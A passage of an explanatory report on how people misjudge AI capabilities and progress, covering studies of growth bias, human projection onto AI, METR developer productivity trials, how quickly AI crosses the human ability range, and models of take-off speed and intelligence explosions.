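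The last study tried to combine the two biases. Its 909 participants read that computers would help with, or take over, 50,000 American jobs in 2018, and that the total would then rise by a fixed 50,000 a year, by 10% a year or by 50% a year. They then rated how much they agreed that computers would reach essentially all jobs by a stated date. People agreed more when computers were helping workers (4.09) than when they were replacing them (3.48), and slightly less when growth was faster. But the stated date also varied. It was 4516 for the fixed rise, 2101 for 10% growth and 2055 for 50% growth, so people may have doubted the fastest version just because its deadline was near. (At 50% a year, the total would pass all 125 million jobs in 2038, 17 years before the date participants saw.) Meikle had expected unpleasant consequences to make the growth bias worse, but found no significant evidence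 that they did.

*Unaware and Unaccepting*, by Meikle and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah, reports two experiments and appeared in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. Several hundred Americans answered questions about how people and AIs might interact decades from now. For one question, they imagined AIs as intelligent as humans 20 years ahead and reported how positive they felt about that future. According to the University of Kansas, the participants underestimated AI capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and they rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The second result resembles that of the chimpanzee study, and the same doubts would apply if the design was similar.

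The participants in the dissertation were not a cross-section of the public either. About six in ten were women, their average age was in the mid-thirties, and all of them already did paid work online. Meikle notes that some Mechanical Turk participants routinely fail his comprehension checks. The task list predates modern chatbots, so the particular answers are now of historical interest. The contrast between people's ignorance of recent achievements and their early dates for human-level AI has lasted better. Like exponential growth bias, motivated reasoning cannot explain those early dates, because people who dread human-level AI should predict a later arrival. If anything, it might distort the experts' forecasts. Meikle suggests that researchers trying to build a machine that passes the Turing test could be too hopeful about succeeding.

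### Guessing the rest from one answer

Most people judge an AI system by asking it a few questions and guessing how it would do on others, rather than from a list of its achievements. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They represent them with the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′.

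Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a certain question right. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. Most people don't think, for example, that a model's answer to a question about a television sitcom shows whether it can add. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to identify pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on.

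Given the text of two questions, BERT predicted far better than chance whether people would revise. The predicted probability of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, in line with the survey responses. Much as they would with a person, people doubted that the AI system could handle complex chemistry after it got an easy question about colours wrong, but a right answer did little to reassure them.

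Language models often answer one question correctly and then fail an easier or very similar one. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of three players in a football puzzle, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle. In both cases, seeing the right answer made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

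To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the results:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, and α sets how much weight the wrong answers get. A person who would use an AI only when at least 99% sure of it has an α of 99, and the score then depends almost entirely on whether people expected the failures. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than the other seven models, but people were less likely to expect the ones it made. It had the best score with equal weights, at 0.569, and the worst with an α of 99, at 0.379, although the best was only 0.392.

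That second result needs some caution because the gaps are small and it uses BERT's imitation of the survey participants' expectations. Vafa and colleagues also studied only inferences from a single answer, and they expect these generalizations to change as people become used to language models.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

Vafa and colleagues let people generalize however they liked. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed a specific rule that people might be using, which they call human projection. When we judge another person's ability at mathematics, we reasonably learn more from a failure on an easy problem than from a failure on a hard one, and more from a success on a hard problem than from a success on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people apply this to AI, with "easy" and "hard" still meaning easy and hard for humans. In their model,

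perceived difficulty for AI = λ · (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) · (true difficulty for AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that machines find hard exactly what people do.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and it failed on roughly a fifth of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people.

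More than 900 participants then predicted ChatGPT's results. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and about a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was almost exactly right, but they expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. They also learned from examples in the way the theory predicts. A success on a very hard problem raised their confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a very easy one, though neither success was a better guide to ChatGPT's other answers.

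Practice did not correct this error. In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to hand a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. At the end, 34% of the people who had worked with a chatty, human-seeming AI chose it for everything, and 55% found the best policy. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box" with no name or personality, 15% chose it for everything and 73% found the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

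Projection can also make people underestimate an AI. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, gives mostly very useful answers but sometimes misunderstands what parents ask. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where in the car to install it and a recommendation of baby food are both useless, but the first is a mistake a person might make. The parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost considerably more confidence in Dewey, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others.

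Related studies report similar results. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews earlier evidence that people judge what an AI can see by their own eyesight, and underrate detection systems that miss something obvious. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices an AI would make in decision problems, and their average predictions were much closer to human choices than to the AI's. That experiment concerned preferences rather than ability, but the participants seem to have reasoned in the same way. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

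The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Reasoning tasks that people find demanding have often been easy to automate, while the perception and movement that a small child manages have been very hard. Dreyfuss and Raux give the modern example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA exam but could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

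In 2026 the paradox still describes a real unevenness in AI abilities, but it is now a poor guide to what AI cannot do. In January, METR's time horizons for reading a screen and clicking were still far shorter than those for software. Yet by autumn GPT-6 Astra had near-perfect scores on both research-level mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles ordinary people can solve without training. Anyone relying on the paradox would have expected the ARC-AGI-3 score to come much later than the mathematics score.

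### The developers who thought they were faster

Most participants in these experiments had seen only a handful of examples. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested whether people who use AI at work judge it better. The 16 experienced programmers in the study worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had contributed to them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks from their projects, about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

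The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy. Converted to a task that takes an hour without AI, the answers were:

| Who, and when | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 37 minutes |
| The developers, beforehand | 46 minutes |
| The developers, looking back | 48 minutes |
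| Measured | 71 minutes |

AI made the work 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Everyone had expected it to make the work faster, and the specialists were further off than the developers. Even after finishing the work, the developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they predicted quite well which tasks would take long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times).

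Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests. A developer who watches the core appear within minutes may well remember that more vividly than the hour of tidying up afterwards. Some developers also found the work less effortful with AI, though the evidence on this was mixed, and it is easy to mistake easier work for faster work.

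The trial covered a few developers who knew their code extremely well. Their projects had high standards and averaged more than a million lines. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result elsewhere and thought it quite possible that later models would speed up the same developers.

Later models probably did speed developers up. From August 2025, METR ran a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without it, and between 30 and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding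 any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The missing tasks are the ones where AI would have helped most, so the true time saving is probably larger. METR (2026) concluded in its February progress report that newer models appear to speed developers up materially.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked at whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may have a useful sense of where AI helps most, even if they exaggerate how much it helps.

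### From the level to the pace

People who misjudge how capable AI is today do not necessarily misjudge how fast it is improving. Someone who always thinks the time horizon is twice its true length will still get its doubling time right. Their dates will be early by one doubling, or about four months at METR's post-2023 rate, and someone who always thinks it is an eighth of its true length will be about 13 months late. Because the time horizon grows so fast, even a large error about its level shifts these dates by only months, as long as the error stays proportionally the same.

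An error that changes size does more damage than a constant one, because correcting it distorts a person's sense of how much AI has improved. In early 2025, METR's developers believed that AI cut an hour's work to 48 minutes, but AI had in fact lengthened the work to 71 minutes. If the later figure for the returning developers is right, an hour's work then took them 49 minutes with AI. Someone who relied on their impression the first time and a stopwatch the second would have concluded that AI had not improved, although the true time had fallen by almost a third. The opposite happens to someone who dismissed chatbots in 2023 after one made a silly mistake and tries one again in 2026, because three years of improvement seem to happen all at once. Similarly, in Dreyfuss and Raux's model of adoption, projection makes people take up AI too late and then use it for too much.

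METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, providing some direct evidence on both level and pace. The median respondent thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. Respondents probably overestimated AI's current effect. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR could inspect published work by two of the seven respondents with the most extreme claims, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

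Yet the same respondents forecast a slowdown. They reported that the factor rose by 0.7 in the past year, and they expected it to rise by only 0.5 in the next, to 2.5. Repeating last year's gain would give 2.7, and repeating last year's percentage growth would give 3.1. This is weak evidence, because the usefulness of AI at work need not grow like a time horizon, and the respondents were volunteers, with a response rate of about 2% among those METR emailed. Still, the group forecast slower growth than a straight line would give, even though they are more likely to overstate the factor than understate it. METR hopes to put the same questions to the same people again, which would show whether the figure they report in 2027 is close to the 2.5 they expected.

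## Whether the human scale misleads us about machines

People often compare an AI system to a kind of person, saying that it writes like a student or does mathematics like a professor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this habit makes machines look much further from genius than they are. If so, people who judge AI by human standards will be surprised by how soon it goes from dull to brilliant, even if they understand compound growth well.

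### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday one runs from a "village idiot" at one end to Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's own scale begins with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and continues a long way past them to minds that nobody has built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later drew the same scale as a chart, and many readers took it as a forecast of how AI would develop. As a forecast, it needs three premises:

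1. All human brains have nearly the same design.
2. Minds with nearly the same design have nearly the same ability, compared with the gap between people and other animals.
3. A small gap in ability takes little time to close, so AI will pass through the human range quickly.

The essay makes no claim about development time. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that people sometimes extend the argument to development time. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. For all we know, he writes, it could then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

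When Yudkowsky showed the scale at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

### Similar brains, different abilities

Differences in brain size among people are tiny next to the gap between people and mice, but not as small next to the gap between people and chimpanzees. A mouse has about 75 million neurons and a person about 85 billion. Brain size varies among people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so nearly everyone lies within a span of six standard deviations. If each step multiplies brain size by 1.1, a mouse is about 74 steps below the average person, and a chimpanzee about 12. tickybob, in *How wide is human level intelligence*, gives a standard deviation of 10 to 17% for the number of neurons in the human cortex. With steps of 17%, the chimpanzee is only seven steps below the average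 person, barely more than the span among people.

Similar brains may still differ greatly in what they can do. In a 2008 reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Anna Salamon distinguished how much design work a mind requires from how much it can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to produce the differences between chimpanzees and people than those between one person and another, so Yudkowsky's scale looks right for design work. It is less obviously right for accomplishments, as Yudkowsky agreed, though he expected the two scales to differ less than his critics thought. He also warned that a biased enough measure, such as how many times someone has invented general relativity, could put Einstein arbitrarily far ahead of other people.

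Ordinary measures also show a wide human range. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen the field, so the range across everyone is presumably wider. However, some of the difference must come from training and effort, so it is a poor measure of how much the minds themselves differ.

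The weakest step is the one from ability to development time. Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank takes an afternoon to fix, because somebody has already designed the rocket car. An inventor whose home-made vehicle has just reached the same slow speed might need two centuries to catch up with the fast ones. Similarly, the smartest people may be better-built copies of the same design as everyone else, and AI developers do not have that design.

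Harmful mutations could produce such a spread of good and bad copies. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better mind. Grace suggests this as a possible explanation but does not measure how much of the variation it accounts for. If it accounts for much, we can infer almost nothing about the pace of AI from the similarity of human brains. AI Impacts accepts that this also undermines the opposite inference, since a wide human range would not by itself show that AI must cross it slowly.

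### Decades from beginner to champion

A more direct test is to measure how long AI took to cross the human range in fields where it has done so. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players before one beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts (2020) and later AI Impacts pages extended the comparison to other fields.

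| Field | Time to reach the human range | Time within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | not given | about 40 years, ending in 1997 |
| English draughts | 4 to 10 years | 33 to 38 years from beginner to superhuman, ending in 1994 |
| Go | up to 19 years | over 30 years from beginner to superhuman, ending in 2017 |
| Backgammon | not given | about 20 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | not given | about 20 years from beginner to high professional |
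| Detecting eye disease caused by diabetes | not given | about 10 years from just below expert to expert |
| Recognising objects in photographs | over 14 years | 3 years from untrained to trained human |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | not given | 2 to 3 years from lower champion to beyond the best human, ending in 2011 |

Yudkowsky's scale predicts that AI will take a long time to reach the bottom of the human range and a short time to pass through it. Image recognition fits this pattern. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI took more than four times as long to reach the level of an untrained person as it then took to reach that of a trained one. Draughts and Go show the opposite. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), programs played at beginner level within ten years of the first attempt,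 then took more than three decades to surpass all human players.

The bottom and top of the range differ between rows, so the durations are only roughly comparable. For eye disease, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers only the last part of the range, which alone took ten years. The *Jeopardy!* figure also starts near the top, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole range would have taken at least a decade. The 40 years for chess cover the climb from an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of about 1300 to 2800, which leaves out the climb from beginner level, at about 800.

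Slow progress through the range of human skill can also end abruptly. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only with a large handicap in its favour. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but by March 2016 AlphaGo had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one. Alexander had once cited those six months as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The progress looked sudden to people who began paying attention in 2015, but those who had followed amateur ratings since the 1980s saw a gradual climb that steepened at the end.

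Most of the tasks on which AI was slow to cross the range of human skill are board games, which may be unrepresentative. People compete seriously at a game partly because practice improves their play so much, and this guarantees a wide range of human skill. Still, the data are enough to reject the idea that AI always crosses the human range quickly.

### Why the crossings were slow

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, so he looked for a way to reconcile it with Grace's data. He doubted that harmful mutations were a sufficient explanation, because they explain why people differ but not why the difference between an average person and Einstein should be comparable to the difference between a mouse and an average person.

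Alexander also suggests that people use very little of their brains' power for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a few operations a second on a machine capable of billions. Perhaps a brain that evolved for swinging through trees plays chess in a similarly indirect way, and strong players have found a more direct one. If so, the range of human skill that chess programs took decades to cross would reflect how well different people can redirect their brains to chess. Alexander raised driving as an objection, because it uses the sight and movement that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him in 2017 to have stalled at a level between the worst and best human drivers.

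He also considered that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and reach human level only on average. But he was puzzled that the average so often fell within the human range. One of his readers suggested that we hold contests between people and machines only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. This seems a good explanation, and it means that the fields with the best records are those where machines spent a long time near human level.

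Finally, Alexander wondered whether people are so far beyond other animals that the range among humans is enormous. He gave illustrative scores of 10 for a mouse, 20 for a chimpanzee, 50 for the village idiot, 100 for an average person and 200 for Einstein. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept gaining four points a year, it would need about 37 more years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. If its score instead doubled every five years, that would take ten years, and if it doubled every four months, eight months. AI could therefore cross even a wide human range quickly, and someone who expects equal yearly gains will overestimate the time needed if the score is doubling.

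A reader of Grace's article pointed out that a chess champion differs from a beginner in years of practice as well as in general intelligence. Similarly, if a language model trained on general text gets extra training in British history, its answers about history may improve enormously without the model becoming any more intelligent. Chess and Go ratings reflect both training and intelligence, while Yudkowsky's argument is only about intelligence.

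Grace had already responded to part of this objection. She argued that if many narrow skills each pass gradually through the human range at different times, their combination should not progress much faster. But she also gave a reason why general AI might progress faster. Each doubling of computer hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, while she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 points. At those rates, gaining 1,500 points would take 25 to 50 doublings of hardware but only five doublings of brain size.

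### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart of the tiny gap was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also recalled winning a bet on the question against his peers, apparently about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

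Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, then started a discussion of this reply. He had long considered the claim the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been about AI, and thought they had never publicly acknowledged the mistake. This confused another researcher, Adam Scholl, who had understood the essay to be about how much room there is above human intelligence, which recent AI progress does not disprove. Shlegeris agreed and took back his criticism, calling his reading sloppy.

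Yudkowsky confirmed that Shlegeris had understood him correctly. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". But he still holds that minds can be far more intelligent than any human, which is what the 2008 essay actually argued.

The size of the error depends on what people thought he had predicted. One participant who used to work at MIRI thought he meant that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Others replied that a few years is still very short by historical standards. Both descriptions are fair, but only the faster timeline would have been a surprising forecast.

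As a rough test of the chart's proportions, suppose that GPT-2, released in February 2019, was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was at least as intelligent as a village idiot. Getting from one to the other took four years, and more than three and a half have passed since, so the next stretch was not tiny in comparison. If AI reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o, as Yudkowsky suggests, the first stretch took a little over five years and the next has lasted two and a half so far. His date fits the chart better, but the proportions are still far off.

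Thane Ruthenis, another participant, blamed the way developers make language models. They train a model to imitate human writing, which takes it from nothing to roughly human level in a single training run lasting months. The internet has plenty of ordinary writing but much less by geniuses, so further progress requires new research. On this view, the chart could still prove accurate for a different kind of AI. Ryan Greenblatt objected that measures such as the time horizon have risen smoothly, with no sign of a slowdown after the early gains from imitation. If anything, their slope has increased. Greenblatt's argument is stronger on measured progress, but we cannot infer from these measurements how a differently built AI would behave.

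### How fast recent systems have crossed

Recent progress is easiest to see in mathematics. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, but in 2023 a leading language model still made mistakes in basic sums. That August, ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems in the school test that Dreyfuss and Raux used. In July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students.

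Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

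AI took 23 months to get from the school test to the olympiad, and another 16 to get from there to the Riemann hypothesis. Because Alpöge is a professional mathematician, the last step partly reflects what an expert and an AI can do together. Even so, both steps took just over three years in total, less than a tenth of the time chess took.

Scores on technical benchmarks give a similar figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to place AI systems and benchmarks on a single scale, so systems can be compared even if they never took the same test. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds human results to that scale. On technical and scientific benchmarks, the best AI systems passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant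 subject in 2025. The tasks are closed-ended and the human experts had limited time, so the Lab does not conclude that AI now exceeds experts in every respect.

Programming has no equally clear scale from beginners to the best humans. METR's time horizon does not provide one, because a beginner and a master may both be able to finish a long task eventually. *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the AI Index 2026, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That rise does not show which programmers the AI systems had overtaken.

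The time horizon is more useful for judging whether progress has sped up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

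Recent AI seems to cross the range of human ability in a few years, while earlier programs took decades. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Some of the difference also arises because the ranges being compared are not the same. The range for recent benchmarks runs from an average person to an expert, while the range for chess and Go runs from near beginner level to beyond the champion.

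### Human level on several scales at once

All these dates depend on measuring ability on a single scale, which is increasingly hard to defend. According to the same AI Index summary that lists the olympiad gold medal, the best model read only 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly. AI systems beat human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark but scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics research. Moravec's paradox describes part of this unevenness, although replicating astrophysics research is hard for people too.

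*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single line with four. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI had passed every human group by the summer of 2026, though according to the paper this may reflect breadth of recall more than an ability to do science. On agentic tasks, which require many steps of independent work, the best systems were just reaching the level of skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed average humans but not experts. A straight-line forecast showed them overtaking the top groups on this measure in 2027 and 2028. The fourth line covers older question-and-answer tests.

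These dates are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model reached a different solution, which shifts the dates by anything from a few months to years. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that the forecast date for fluid intelligence could be too late.

"Human-level" can therefore refer to very different moments. It could mean when AI passes people in its strongest area, which happened years ago, or when it passes them on an average of many tasks. It could also mean when AI is no longer worse than a competent person at anything important, which the clocks show had not happened. A system can match the human average without resembling any human, because it can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

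The crossing also takes longest under the strictest meaning. Suppose AI takes three years to go from beginner to expert in each of ten fields, but starts one year later in each field than in the one before. A specialist in any one field sees the crossing take three years, but AI needs 12 years to match people across all ten. For six of those years, AI is at expert level in at least one field and still below beginners in another.

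Alexander once illustrated a sudden take-off with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and, by 1 February, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The example presents both feats as signs of the same general intelligence. In 2026, an AI helped to prove the hypothesis while other AIs still had trouble telling the time.

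## Take-off speed and whether anyone could see it coming

Take-off is AI's progress from roughly human level to far beyond it, and its speed determines how long people would have to notice and respond. Alexander's imaginary AI completes its take-off in less than a month. Estimates range from minutes to centuries, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they measure take-off differently.

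### Three measures of take-off

Nick Bostrom classifies take-offs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' summary of his book *Superintelligence*, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories need an agreed start and finish, which people rarely specify.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines take-off speed by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off would mean very fast growth, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

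Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, and estimates that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. In his simulations, the transition takes a median of 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. The period he studies ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, since AI that can do every cognitive task is human-level AI by a strict definition. His best guess is that getting from there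 to AI far better than people at nearly everything would take less than a year.

The same take-off can be slow by one measure and fast by another. Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive work in 2030 and all of it in 2040, and far surpasses people 18 months later. But companies and regulators hold back its use, so the economy grows normally until 2040 and then doubles in a year. By Davidson's measure this take-off lasts ten years, which is slow by his standards, since he personally gave an 80% chance of ten years or less. It is fast by Christiano's test, because the economy did not first double over four years, and moderate by Bostrom's.

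*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a similar course of events, in which AI improves gradually but barely affects the economy until it is about to transform it. A reply to the post offers a simple model with more warning. AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the last years before the first one-year doubling look like this:

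| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output rises 1.98-fold in the first four years, so this case just misses Christiano's definition of slow take-off. A little growth in human output would be enough to meet it. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, total output would rise only 1.5-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and take-off would be fast.

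The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish take-off in capabilities from take-off in impact. Someone who watches only the impact would notice take-off late. In year 1 of the table, AI output triples but the economy grows by an unremarkable 2.4%.

### How AI progress could feed itself

The main reason to expect a fast take-off comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

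Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated take-off speed as an open question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence results when an AI applies its intelligence to improving AI. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While k was below 1, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

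Someone who watched only the meter would have seen several harmless rises before the one that kept going. Fermi announced in advance which rise would continue, because he understood uranium well enough to calculate k. Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make that kind of prediction for AI.

Economists have since supplied equations. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a common one, which assumes that AIs do all the research:

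dA/dt = δ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the available computing power, so C · A is the amount of research labour the AIs supply. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find once the easy ones have gone, and δ is a constant. With computing power fixed, the equation simplifies to

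dA/dt = constant · A^(1 + λ − β)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Researchers express the balance between the two exponents as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β:

- if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last
- if r is exactly 1, doublings take equally long and growth is exponential
- if r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last

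Davidson's model also includes investment and better chips. He estimates that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as training AI to do 20% of them. In his best-guess scenario, closing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five when AI helps with the research and the wider economy. When he allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median is about three years.

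### Whether the returns are high enough

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But progress could be slower because experiments need computing power, data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can last three months or more. The paper finds the evidence on these obstacles mixed or missing.

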